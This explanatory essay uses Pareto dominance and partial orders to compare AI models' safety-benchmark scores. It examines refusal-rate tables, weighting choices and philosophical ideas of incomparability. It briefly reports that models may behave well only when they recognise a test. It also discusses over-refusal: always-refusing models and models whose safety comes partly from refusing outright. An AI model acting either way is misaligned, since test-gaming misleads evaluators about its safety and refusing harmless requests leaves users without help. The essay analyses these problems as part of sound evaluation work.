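# Pareto dominance and partial orders for comparing AI models on safety

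## Comparing models by several safety scores

Pareto dominance is a rule for comparing things that have several scores. Under this rule, AI model A is safer than model B if A does at least as well as B on every measured aspect of safety and better on at least one. The rule is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto and is standard in economics and in engineering design, where a part may have to be cheap, light and strong. Nobody has to decide how much one aspect of safety matters compared with another, but the rule often can't rank two models. For example, if A is better at refusing to help with cyberattacks and B is better at refusing to write abusive content, the rule ranks neither above the other.

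In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compiled the scores of eight AI models on a safety test called AIR-Bench 2024. The scores came from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests and publishes the results. AIR-Bench consists of requests that a model should refuse. A model's score is the share it appropriately refuses, so higher is safer and 1 is the maximum.

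The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which prints the same table, reports that the test has 5,694 items in 314 narrow risk categories. The categories fall into four domains: system and operational risks (such as cybersecurity and operational misuse), content safety risks (such as child sexual abuse material), societal risks (such as surveillance), and legal and rights-related risks (such as privacy violations and defamation).

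| Model | System and operational | Content | Societal | Legal and rights | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
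| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba Cloud) | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the table is useful as a worked example, not as a guide to which models are safest now. It also compares specific models rather than companies. For Z.ai and Alibaba, the rest of the Institute's report mostly assesses different models, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max.

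The scores measure something fairly narrow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) credits AIR-Bench with grounding its categories in 8 government regulations and 16 corporate policies. It objects that the test examines each model in isolation, one message and one reply at a time, which misses risks that arise from longer use or from the setting in which people deploy the model. The test also contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything, including harmless questions, would get a perfect score in all four columns. Below, "safer" means safer on these four measures.

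### Dominance, ties and incomparability

Each of the four domains is a criterion, meaning one measured aspect of safety. A model's score vector is the list of its scores on the criteria, in a fixed order. Claude's is (0.81, 0.88, 0.97, 0.95) and GPT-5's is (0.98, 0.83, 0.95, 0.95).

Write aᵢ for model A's score on criterion number i, and bᵢ for model B's. Then:

- A dominates B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every criterion and aᵢ > bᵢ on at least one.
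- A strictly dominates B if aᵢ > bᵢ on every criterion.
- A and B are tied if aᵢ = bᵢ on every criterion.
- A and B are incomparable if A has the higher score on at least one criterion and B has the higher score on at least one other.

For any two models with complete scores, exactly one of four things is true: A dominates B, B dominates A, they are tied, or they are incomparable. Strict dominance is a special case of dominance, so it does not add a fifth. The definition of dominance is the usual one in optimisation. Zitzler (2005) defines it in nearly the same words in *Tutorial on EMO*, a set of conference slides on searching for good solutions under several objectives, and adds that other definitions are possible. Some writers use "strictly dominates" for plain dominance as defined in the list above, so it helps to check which one a source means.

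Qwen3 strictly dominates Llama 4 because it scores higher in all four columns (0.61 to 0.55, 0.81 to 0.78, 0.86 to 0.72, 0.88 to 0.79). Claude and GPT-5 are incomparable because each scores higher than the other on at least one criterion. GPT-5 is well ahead on system and operational risks, 0.98 to 0.81, but Claude is ahead on content, 0.88 to 0.83, and slightly ahead on societal risks. Both score 0.95 on legal and rights-related risks, but an equal score on one criterion does not make two models tied in the sense defined above, which requires the whole vectors to match.

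If the test had no system and operational column, Claude would score (0.88, 0.97, 0.95) and GPT-5 would score (0.83, 0.95, 0.95). Claude would then dominate GPT-5, though not strictly, because their last scores are equal. The verdict on a pair of models depends on the choice of criteria, and here removing one column changes it from "neither is safer" to "Claude is safer".

### Why the result is a partial order

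A partial order is a consistent ordering that may leave some pairs unranked. Dominance is based on the relation "at least as good on every criterion", which is a partial order because it has three properties.

The relation "at least as good on every criterion" is reflexive, meaning that every model is at least as good as itself. It is transitive: if A is at least as good as B on every criterion, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For example, Claude beats Qwen3 on every criterion and Qwen3 beats Llama 4 on every criterion, so we know that Claude also beats Llama 4 without comparing them directly. The relation is also antisymmetric, meaning that if A and B are each at least as good as the other on every criterion, they have the same score vector.

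The partial order is on score vectors rather than on models, because antisymmetry would fail if two different models had identical scores. Models with the same score vector share one place in the order and count as tied. No two of the eight models in the table are tied, and with four scores given to two decimal places, a tie would be a coincidence.

Dominance excludes ties, so no model dominates itself and no two models dominate each other, but transitivity still holds. Such a relation is called a strict partial order, a term unrelated to strict dominance. A total order ranks every pair. Any single score produces one, apart from ties, so a leaderboard with one number per model always has a complete ranking, while a table with four numbers per model may not.

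### Going through the pairs

Eight models make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. The Institute does not publish a count of dominance pairs, so the figures below are calculated from its table.

Claude and GPT-5 each score higher than the other six models on all four criteria, although GPT-5's margin over Qwen3 on content is small (0.83 to 0.81). That gives 12 dominance pairs. Claude and GPT-5 are incomparable with each other, and the 15 pairs among the other six models remain.

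Qwen3 dominates Llama 4, Grok-4, GLM and R1. Gemini dominates Grok-4, GLM and R1, and so does Llama 4. GLM dominates R1. That is 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11 more dominance pairs, and the remaining four are incomparable:

- Gemini and Llama 4: Gemini is ahead on everything except content, where Llama 4 leads 0.78 to 0.73.
- Gemini and Qwen3: Gemini leads on system and operational risks, 0.64 to 0.61, and Qwen3 leads on the rest.
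- Grok-4 and R1: Grok-4 leads on system and operational risks, 0.30 to 0.28, and R1 leads on the rest.
- Grok-4 and GLM: Grok-4 leads on system and operational risks, 0.30 to 0.29, and GLM leads on the rest.

There are 23 dominance pairs and 5 incomparable pairs. All 23 dominance pairs are strict, because the only tie in any column is between Claude and GPT-5, which both score 0.95, and those two models are incomparable.

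Dominance settles 82% of the pairs in this table, a large share for a rule that allows no trade-offs between criteria. It settles so many because the models differ greatly in how much they refuse overall, and a model that refuses more in one domain mostly refuses more in the others. Without the system and operational column, four of the five incomparable pairs would become dominance pairs, leaving only Gemini and Llama 4 incomparable. Some pairs are incomparable only because of a very small difference. GLM would dominate Grok-4 if not for a lead of 0.01 for Grok-4, which may be no more than sampling error.

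### A frontier model and a single best model

The frontier of a set of models consists of those that no other model in the set dominates. (In "frontier AI", the word instead refers to the most capable models.) Here the frontier is Claude and GPT-5. Each of the other six has at least two models that dominate it.

Being on the frontier is a weaker property than being the best. A single best model would have to be at least as good as every other model on every criterion, and this table has no such model. Claude does worse than GPT-5 on system and operational risks but better on content. Amartya Sen makes the same distinction in *Reason and Justice*. He calls an option "maximal" if it is not judged worse than any other available option, and "optimal" if it is at least as good as all of them. An optimal option is always maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal when the ordering is partial.

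Eight months later, the same test had a single best model. The table in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, lists newer models from the same companies and adds the French developer Mistral. Meta's new model, Muse Spark, had no scores, so it is not in the order. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 0.94, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.97 and dominates every other model with scores. The next closest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 0.89, 0.87, 0.97 and 0.97. GLM 5.1 scored higher on the first two criteria and the same on the other two, so its dominance over GPT-5.5 is not strict.

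The finding that GPT-5.5 is dominated may also depend on rounding, because the published scores have only two decimals and the two models tie on the last two criteria. If the unrounded figures put GPT-5.5 ahead by a thousandth on either one, the pair would be incomparable and the frontier would have two members again. Ties matter more for dominance than for an average, which a difference of a thousandth would barely change.

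### Drawing the order

A list of 23 dominance pairs is hard to take in, so people usually draw them as a Hasse diagram, in which a downward path from A to B means that A dominates B. The diagram is named after the German mathematician Helmut Hasse, who used it effectively, though others had drawn such diagrams earlier.

Many of the 23 pairs don't need their own line in the diagram, because dominance is transitive. Once there is a line from Claude down to Qwen3 and another from Qwen3 down to Llama 4, the path already shows that Claude dominates Llama 4. A line from A to B belongs in the diagram only if there is no third model that A dominates and that dominates B.

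The frontier models, Claude and GPT-5, go at the top of the diagram, side by side with no line between them. Gemini and Qwen3, which only those two dominate, go in the next row. Claude and GPT-5 each have a line to both, making four lines in total. Llama 4 goes below Qwen3, joined to it by one line. It has no line to Gemini because the two are incomparable.

Grok-4 and GLM go on the next level down. Gemini and Llama 4 each dominate both of them with nothing in between, which adds four lines. Qwen3 also dominates both, but the paths through Llama 4 already show this. R1 goes at the bottom, connected only to GLM. Grok-4 has no model below it.

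The finished diagram represents all 23 dominance pairs with 10 lines. The longest downward paths start at either Claude or GPT-5 and run through Qwen3, Llama 4 and GLM to R1. The models on any downward path are totally ordered, with no unranked pairs.

A model placed higher in the diagram does not necessarily dominate one placed lower. Gemini sits higher than Llama 4 in this layout, but no downward path joins them, so they are incomparable. Unlike ties, incomparability is not transitive. Gemini is incomparable with both Llama 4 and Qwen3, but Qwen3 dominates Llama 4.

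A patient reader could compare eight models without the picture, but HELM's own leaderboard for the test is much bigger. *AIR-Bench 2024*, a data page from the Stanford lab AIMS, reports 66 models, up from 22 in the original paper. Comparing 66 models involves 2,145 pairs.

### What the averages leave out

The last column of the November 2025 table ranks every pair of models. Its figures match the unweighted mean of the four scores, apart from rounding. GPT-5 is first with 0.93 and Claude is second with 0.90.

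An average like this can never contradict dominance. If A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one, then any average that gives every criterion positive weight is higher for A. The averages therefore agree with all 23 dominance pairs. They also rank the models in the other five pairs, but those rankings depend on the weights.

GPT-5 scores 0.17 higher than Claude on system and operational risks, 0.05 lower on content risks and 0.02 lower on societal risks, and the two tie on the last criterion. These differences sum to 0.10, so GPT-5 leads by 0.025 when the four criteria are weighted equally. If system and operational risks get a weight of 10% and the other three criteria 30% each, Claude leads with an average of 0.921 to GPT-5's 0.917. With the other three weighted equally, the order switches when the weight on system and operational risks drops below about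 12%. Somebody who runs a chat service for teenagers might well choose weights like that, but somebody who gives a model access to company servers probably would not. The equal-weight averages of 0.93 and 0.90 don't show that the ranking depends on this choice, or that GPT-5's whole lead comes from one criterion.

The order of some other incomparable pairs depends less on the choice of weights. If the other categories split the remaining weight equally, Grok-4 averages higher than GLM only when system and operational risks get over 95% of the total. Dominance still classifies this pair as incomparable, just like Claude and GPT-5.

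A published average can also be inconsistent with the domain scores, and readers who see only the average can't detect this. In the July 2026 table, Gemini 3.1 Pro has an average of 0.77, but its four domain scores range from 0.81 to 0.85. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score, so either the average comes from different data or one of the figures is wrong.

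## The case for requiring no loss on any criterion

An average depends on its weights, and readers who would choose different ones have no reason to accept its ranking. Dominance avoids this problem, but it gives a model no credit for three large leads if the model is slightly behind on a fourth criterion. The argument for such a severe rule has four premises:

1. Each criterion bears on safety, so a difference in its score matters.
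2. People agree on each criterion's direction, meaning which end of the scale is safer.
3. They do not agree on an exchange rate between criteria, meaning how large a gain on one makes up for a given loss on another.
4. Nobody should call A safer than B unless every acceptable exchange rate gives that verdict.

The conclusion is that people should call A safer than B only if A dominates B.

Agreement on which criteria matter, and on which direction is safer for each, is enough to show that a dominating model is safer. It does better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other, so there is no loss to weigh against its gains. The premises about exchange rates between criteria are meant to show that no weaker condition is enough, and most critics object to that part of the argument.

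Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985) makes a related point about the Pareto principle in economics, which holds that a change is an improvement if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. The economists who disputed this principle, including Sen, doubted that individual welfare was the only thing that mattered, but they did not question the reasoning from dominance. Likewise, somebody who thinks a dominating AI model is not really safer probably objects to the list of criteria.

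### Every set of weights and every scoring rule

If any set of non-negative weights is acceptable, the step from the premises to dominance depends on a short theorem: A is at least as good as B on every criterion if and only if A's weighted sum is at least as high as B's for every set of non-negative weights.

To prove it, first suppose that A is at least as good on every criterion. With weights w₁ to wₙ, A's weighted sum minus B's is

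w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ).

Each term is a non-negative weight times a non-negative difference, so the total can't be negative.

Now suppose A is behind B on some criterion k. If all the weight is on k, B's weighted sum is higher, so at least one set of weights ranks B above A.

The proof also works without putting all the weight on one criterion, which few people would do. Suppose A trails B by d on criterion k and its leads elsewhere add up to G. If the other criteria all have the same weight, B has the higher weighted sum whenever k's weight is more than G/d times that weight. In the November 2025 table, GLM trails Grok-4 by 0.01 on system and operational risks and leads by a total of 0.59 on the rest. Grok-4 therefore has the higher sum once system and operational risks count for more than 59 times as much as each other domain. The version of the theorem for strictly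 positive weights is that A dominates B exactly when every such set of weights gives A the higher sum.

Weighted sums treat a gain of 0.1 as worth the same at every level, which many people would reject. Somebody might instead judge a model by its worst score or by how many criteria it passes. The theorem covers these rules too. A scoring function is non-decreasing if raising one of the scores never lowers the result. A is at least as good as B on every criterion exactly when every non-decreasing function scores A at least as high as B.

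If A scores at least as high as B on every criterion, replacing B's scores with A's one at a time never lowers a score, so a non-decreasing function of the scores never falls and ranks A at least as high as B. Conversely, if A scores lower than B on some criterion k, the function that returns only the score on k is non-decreasing and ranks B higher.

Allowing all these extra rules therefore doesn't remove any rankings, though some of the rules can turn a dominance pair into a tie. For example, Qwen3 dominates Llama 4, so no non-decreasing rule can put Llama 4 ahead, but a rule that only checks whether every score is above 0.5 ties them because both pass.

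Dominance also depends only on the order of the scores within each column. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that it is therefore unaffected by any change of scale that preserves this order, and that it works with ratings such as "poor, fair, good". To average a percentage and a rating, an evaluator must first decide how many points "fair" is worth.

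### Sen's intersection of orderings

Economists take the intersection of several orderings by keeping only the rankings that all of them share. Equal weights and weights suited to a chat service for teenagers order Claude and GPT-5 differently, but both place these two models above the other six. The intersection keeps both above the six and leaves them unranked against each other.

Amartya Sen developed this approach for adding up people's welfare when nobody can say exactly how one person's gain compares with another's loss. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had considered only two extremes, full comparability and none. His example of a case in between was the burning of Rome, which delighted the emperor Nero and hurt the other Romans. Under the Pareto rule, Rome before the fire and Rome after it are incomparable, because Nero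 gained. Most people would still say that total welfare fell. To reach that conclusion, they only need to believe that the exchange rate between Nero's pleasure and another Roman's suffering lies within some range.

Sen's method lets the weights vary over a range and keeps only the verdicts that hold for every set of weights in that range. If the range contains one set of weights, the result is an ordinary weighted ranking. If it contains every non-negative set, the only verdicts left are those of dominance. Dominance is thus the most cautious version of Sen's approach, but Sen wrote in the 1985 lectures that it was very unlikely to be adequate for all the comparisons people want to make, and that it would also need some reasoning about relative importance.

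Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain that economists use such "unanimity" orderings because there is usually some agreement about the general character of the function that weighs people's positions, but not enough to write down an exact formula. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, make a similar case for pandemic response and global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much weight to give to inequality. Their work builds on representing an incomplete ordering by a set of functions, so that one option ranks above another when every function ranks it higher. For dominance, one function for each column of the table is enough, so comparing four pairs of numbers shows whether one model does at least as well as another under all of the infinitely many possible weightings.

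Voting theory also leads to the same rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, under a few mild conditions, no method can turn several people's rankings into one complete ranking unless a single person's preferences always decide. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark drops the requirement that the result be complete. Society then prefers one option to another whenever every member of some fixed group does, and it leaves the pair unranked whenever two members of that group have opposite preferences.

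The theorem also applies with criteria in place of people. If no criterion has a special status, the group must include all of them, so any conflict between two criteria leaves the models unranked. Weymark uses the theorem to derive the strong Pareto rule, the counterpart of dominance for people's preferences. Arrow's result doesn't apply to an average, because an average uses the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But comparing gaps on different criteria requires the exchange rate that people couldn't agree on.

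### When a better score doesn't mean a safer model

In his 1985 lectures, Sen distinguishes what is valuable in itself from what only helps to bring it about, such as income. A safety test score also belongs in the second group, because what matters is harm to people, and a model's refusal of a test prompt is only evidence about that harm.

The evidence a score provides can get weaker over time. Schuff and colleagues studied systems that answer questions and pick out the sentences supporting each answer. They asked 75 crowdworkers to rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, and compared the ratings with automatic scores. Most of the correlations were below 0.5. Over successive 12-month windows, the correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak, and in some cases negative. The study covered only ten real systems,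 and the ratings concerned explanations rather than safety. But AI developers also have an incentive to improve their published safety scores, so the same could happen to those scores.

A good score may also mean only that the model recognised the test. Language models can sometimes tell a test prompt from a real request, and a model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is.

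Judging also introduces errors. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels on 236 model responses. Trained safety classifiers agreed with the human labels 69% to 87% of the time, while language models that judged each response against criteria written for that prompt agreed 89% to 95% of the time.

These problems can make a dominance comparison misleading because they can affect every column at once. A model that recognises safety tests may score higher on all of them, and so may a model whose style pleases the judge. Such a model could dominate another that behaves better in ordinary use. Agreement across all four columns would look like strong evidence, even though the same error had raised every score. Requiring agreement among all weightings doesn't help, since every weighting uses the same bad scores.

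### Criteria with no agreed direction

If lower numbers are safer on some criterion, we can easily adjust for this by subtracting the score from its maximum or counting reductions as improvements. Things that people want more of in some cases and less of in others are harder to handle. Sen calls these "mixed" objects and says they cause real difficulty for dominance reasoning.

The refusal rate is the standard example of a mixed object in AI safety, because it counts both good and bad refusals. Refusing a request for a bomb recipe is good, but refusing to say which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is bad and may get somebody hurt. Sen suggests that most mixed objects are only means to other ends, and that identifying those ends will often remove the problem. For refusals, this means separately measuring the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests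 that it answers, since a higher share is better in both cases.

The choice of criteria can change the verdict. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and 5%. A has the higher refusal rate on both kinds of request, so it dominates B if a higher refusal rate always counts as better. If the criteria are instead refusal of harmful requests and compliance with harmless ones, A scores (0.95, 0.80) and B scores (0.90, 0.95). The models are then incomparable, because A is better on the first criterion and B is better on the second.

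The no-loss requirement is hard to apply when people disagree about whether a model should answer a request. Instructions for picking a lock, for example, are useful to both a locked-out tenant and a burglar. If a table includes a refusal rate for such requests, some readers will give it a positive weight and others a negative one. A verdict that model A is better than model B has to hold for both groups, including those who care about little else, so A's refusal rate can be neither lower nor higher than B's. A single contested criterion can therefore make almost every pair of models incomparable, which is a good reason to report it separately.

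### When a tiny loss cancels a large gain

GLM does not dominate Grok-4 because it trails by 0.01 on one domain, even though it leads by much more on the other three. Many people think this discredits the rule.

Calling two models "incomparable" means that ranking them requires a view about how to weight the criteria, not that they are equally safe. Anyone who finds the 0.01 difference trivial has such a view and can state it.

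A small deficit can also be important. A deficit of 0.01 in refusal rate means one fewer refusal in every hundred harmful requests. If the requests concern nerve agents, that may matter more than a gap of 0.20 on defamation.

But these replies don't fully defend the premise about exchange rates. Taken literally, it allows every set of weights, including one that gives a single domain 96% of the total, which hardly anyone would accept. People who can't agree on exact weights often agree that some are absurd. Tolerating small losses or narrowing the range of weights would meet the objection more directly. As long as the weights stay positive, narrowing the range preserves every dominance ranking and can add others, because a ranking then has to hold under fewer sets of weights.

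One can also object that uncertainty about the weights is not enough reason to leave two models unranked when acceptable weights give different rankings. A person who is unsure about the weights could treat them as random and rank models by their expected weighted sums. A model's expected sum equals its weighted sum at the average weights, so this method ranks pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

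The case for declining to rank two models is stronger when readers disagree about how to weight the criteria. Someone who publishes the sentence "A is safer than B" has no obvious authority to average those readers' views. If A dominates B, all of them can accept the sentence. If the models are incomparable, the writer can still say "A is safer than B for a service with these priorities", which readers with other priorities can also accept.

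### A model that refuses everything

A model that refused every request would get perfect AIR-Bench scores and strictly dominate all eight models in the November 2025 table. Averaging the scores would also rank it first, so neither method avoids the problem if refusing harmful requests is the only criterion.

Adding the share of harmless requests answered as a fifth criterion only partly helps. The always-refusing model scores 0 on it and no longer dominates the others. But its perfect scores on the first four criteria are hard to match, and it stays on the frontier unless another model also refuses every harmful request and answers at least one harmless question.

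Real models can show a milder form of this. Li and colleagues tested 11 models and scored usefulness separately from safety, on a scale from 0 to 3. A bare refusal earned 1. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave few unsafe answers, but its usefulness was below 1.5 in most risk categories. The study suggests that its safety may partly come from refusing outright. Qwen3.6-27B had usefulness scores above 2 and an unsafe rate mostly below 15%. If usefulness is a criterion, a model like GPT-OSS-120B still stays on the frontier unless a more useful model has an unsafe rate at least as low.

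Low usefulness doesn't guarantee safety either. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 1.43 for usefulness and gave unsafe answers 41% of the time.

Schuff and colleagues ran into a similar problem. They built one of their artificial systems to give random answers supported by the correct evidence. This system was on the frontier for six measures from the user study, along with seven others out of 15. A system that beats every other system on one measure is on the frontier, regardless of its scores on the other five.

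Setting a minimum standard works better than adding another criterion. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing language models for business software. The method removes models that fail hard requirements, such as a minimum accuracy, before finding the frontier among the rest. It also tests each measure on a "null agent" that does nothing. If the null agent does well, the measure needs fixing before anyone uses it to compare models.

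The equivalent for safety comparisons is to run an always-refusing program through the same tests and require every real model to answer, say, 90% of harmless requests. People still have to agree on the 90%, but that is easier than agreeing on how many harmless answers are worth one harmful one. The minimum affects which models are compared, but not the order among those that qualify.

### Somebody still has to choose a model

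A hospital has to pick one model, and if neither of two candidates dominates the other, a single score may seem unavoidable.

Dominance can still narrow the hospital's choice. Grynets and colleagues prove that a finite set of models always has a frontier. If we start with any model and keep moving to one that dominates it, we must eventually reach a model that nothing dominates, because dominance never runs in a circle. The model with the highest weighted sum is on the frontier for any positive weights the hospital prefers. The hospital can therefore discard the dominated models first and apply its weights to the rest without losing its best option.

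Choosing a model this way doesn't require claiming that it is safer in general. A school and a software company could read the same table and reasonably choose different models. Li and colleagues report three models with overall unsafe rates between 18.6% and 20.9%, which a single score would hardly distinguish. Of the three, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest unsafe rate on suicide and self-harm (20.1%, against 13.0% for Kimi-K2.6) but the lowest on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks (13.7%, against 18.8% for the worst of the three). The school would probably care more about suicide and self-harm.

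A system's rank can also depend heavily on which single score is used. In the study by Schuff and colleagues, one system came fourth among the real systems on the leaderboard's official score and third on human ratings of usability, but last on a measure of how well its answers matched its explanations.

Schuff and colleagues suggest ranking models in layers instead. The models on the frontier share first place, those on the frontier of the remaining models share second place, and so on. This needs no weights, but it ranks some models above others that they don't dominate. In the November 2025 table, Gemini would be in second place and Llama 4 in third, although the two are incomparable.

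Sometimes an official needs a single number, for instance to decide which of two models gets the only approval. Composite indices exist for such cases, and no argument for dominance shows that they are useless. But an official who uses one is deciding how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another, and should state that amount.

### Adding, duplicating and splitting criteria

In the November 2025 table, GPT-5 leads Claude by 0.10 in total, but Claude leads by 0.05 on content. Adding three more copies of the content column shifts the total by 0.15 in Claude's favor, which gives Claude the higher average. Dominance doesn't change, because the copies only repeat an inequality that was already there. Adding a column for the average of the others doesn't change it either, because a model that is at least as good on every column also has at least as good an average.

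Two tests of the same ability are rarely exact copies, though. If two models are close, sampling error may put one ahead on the first test and the other ahead on the second, which makes them incomparable. This is less likely when the differences between models are large. Schuff and colleagues found seven layers, with one system in first place, when they used automatic scores, many of which were slightly different measures of the same answers. The measures from the user study gave only three layers, with eight systems in first place.

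Adding a criterion can make two models incomparable where one previously dominated the other, but it can never make incomparable models comparable. If model A is better on one criterion and model B is better on another, adding more criteria changes neither fact.

Requiring no loss on any criterion lets developers keep a weak model from being dominated. In the November 2025 table, six of the other seven models dominate DeepSeek's R1. If DeepSeek added one test on which R1 got the highest score, no model would dominate it and it would join the frontier. Schuff and colleagues warn that someone could game their layered leaderboard in this way, by optimising for a single measure. But one extra test would seldom lift a model from near the bottom to the top of a ranking by average score.

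A developer can't make its model dominate an incomparable rival by adding a test. It would have to remove a criterion. For example, Claude dominates GPT-5 if the system and operational column is dropped. A developer might also publish a new test with results for its own model only. Grynets and colleagues leave a model out of the frontier calculation if it lacks a score on any criterion, which is sensible when a score is missing by accident but would exclude the rivals in this case.

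The best protection is to fix the criteria, and state why each one bears on safety, before anyone sees the results. Grynets and colleagues freeze each test plan in advance and store a hash of it, a short code that would almost certainly change if somebody altered the plan. Readers can use a record like this to spot late additions, but not to judge whether the original list was fair.

Splitting a criterion into parts has a similar effect to adding one. Suppose the old score was a weighted average of the new ones, with positive weights. If model A was ahead of model B on the old criterion, it must be ahead on at least one part, so an incomparable pair stays incomparable. But if A dominated B before the split, it may no longer do so, because A can be ahead on the average and behind on a part. In the three-model comparison by Li and colleagues, unsafe rates for crime and violence differed by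 only 0.3 percentage points, but the rates for animal welfare, within that category, differed by 8.3 points.

Merging criteria can hide such reversals, and it also reintroduces exchange rates between them. Each AIR-Bench domain merges many narrow risk categories. If a domain score is the share of prompts that a model appropriately refuses, a category with twice as many prompts counts twice as much. Dominance across the four domains needs no weights between domains, but each domain score already weights its categories by their number of prompts.

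## What it means for two models to be incomparable

When the dominance rule leaves Claude and GPT-5 unranked, it's easy to assume that the two are about equally safe. But a missing ranking can have four different explanations:

- The models are equally safe, as they would be if all their scores matched.
- The criteria conflict, because each model is better than the other on at least one.
- "Safer overall" is too vague to settle the matter, because nothing in its meaning fixes how much each criterion counts.
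- There is a right answer, but nobody knows it. The test data may be too few, in which case the pair is unresolved, or people may not know the right weights.

Two models are incomparable under the dominance rule if each does better than the other on at least one criterion, which anyone can check from the scores. Such a conflict doesn't rule out other explanations for why neither model can be ranked as safer. Someone could accept that Claude and GPT-5 each lead on some criterion and still think that "safer overall" is vague, or that some unknown set of weights is correct.

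Philosophers often mean something stronger by "incomparable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable only if no positive relation of value holds between them. Below, "incomparable" keeps its meaning for score vectors, and "no comparison holds" expresses the philosophers' stronger claim.

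### The small-improvement test

The small-improvement test can show that two options are not equally good. Suppose A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, just as adding a gram to one of two equally heavy parcels makes it heavier than the other. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally good.

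In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) credits the philosopher Ronald de Sousa with introducing the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to R. Duncan Luce in 1958, who attributed it to Howard Raiffa.

In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table of AIR-Bench scores, Claude has 0.88 on content. If that score rose to 0.89 and the others stayed the same, the improved Claude would dominate the real one. It still wouldn't dominate GPT-5, which leads on system and operational risks by 0.98 to 0.81. Claude and GPT-5 are therefore not tied, because any improvement to Claude would break a tie. Even a perfect content score would leave the two models incomparable.

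The test takes only arithmetic for dominance, but applying it to overall safety takes judgement. Someone who gives system and operational risks about 12% of the weight and splits the rest equally regards the two models as equally safe, so for them the extra 0.01 makes Claude safer. Someone without such exact weights would probably say that neither model is safer and that the extra 0.01 doesn't change this.

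Chang uses a cup of coffee and a cup of tea to answer the objection that the second person is only unsure. You can know that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. Nobody can judge which AI model is safer with the authority they have about their own taste. For cases without that authority, Chang imagines a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this, not just a failure to find a winner. An evaluator who had studied two models that closely could reach the same kind of conclusion about their safety, but four scores per model are much weaker evidence.

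According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the test also can't distinguish real incomparability from vagueness in "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". If it is indeterminate whether Claude is safer than GPT-5, it may well remain indeterminate after a gain of 0.01.

### Why incomparable models can't share a grade as "equally safe"

Incomparable doesn't mean equally safe, because equality is transitive and incomparability isn't. Gemini is incomparable with both Qwen3 and Llama 4, but Qwen3 beats Llama 4 in all four domains. If incomparable models were equally safe, Qwen3 and Llama 4 would both be as safe as Gemini, and therefore as safe as each other.

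This causes trouble for letter grades. Suppose an evaluator gives the same grade to any two models that are incomparable. The eight models in the table then fall into three grades:

- Claude and GPT-5
- Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama 4
- Grok-4, GLM and R1

The grades are in the correct order, since every model in a higher grade dominates every model in a lower one. But the models within the middle and bottom grades are not all equally safe, because Qwen3 dominates Llama 4 in the middle grade and GLM dominates R1 in the bottom one. The grades alone don't show these differences.

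Two models can receive the same published grade and still be incomparable. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* (2026) grades models on criteria such as adherence to human rights principles and historical accuracy. Its preliminary table gives a B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 71, 100 and 66, so it dominates GPT-5.4, which scores 60, 100 and 64. GPT-5.5 scores 59, 100 and 68, so it is incomparable with both. The B is a reasonable label for a range of overall scores (79, 76 and 75), but it doesn't show that the three models are equally safe.

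### Parity

Most philosophers have assumed that if two things are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse than it, or equally good. Chang argues for a fourth possibility, that they are "on a par".

Chang's example assumes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that, by the small-improvement test, they are not equally creative. It then adds a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, whom Chang names Talentlessi. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang's premise is that one small change in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into a pair for which no comparison holds. Applying this premise to each step back up the series implies that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. Since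 neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, they are on a par.

We can build the same kind of series for models by lowering GPT-5's score on system and operational risks by 0.01 at a time. After 17 steps the score is 0.81, equal to Claude's, and Claude dominates the weakened model. If no single step can change whether the two models are comparable, then Claude and the real GPT-5 are comparable in overall safety.

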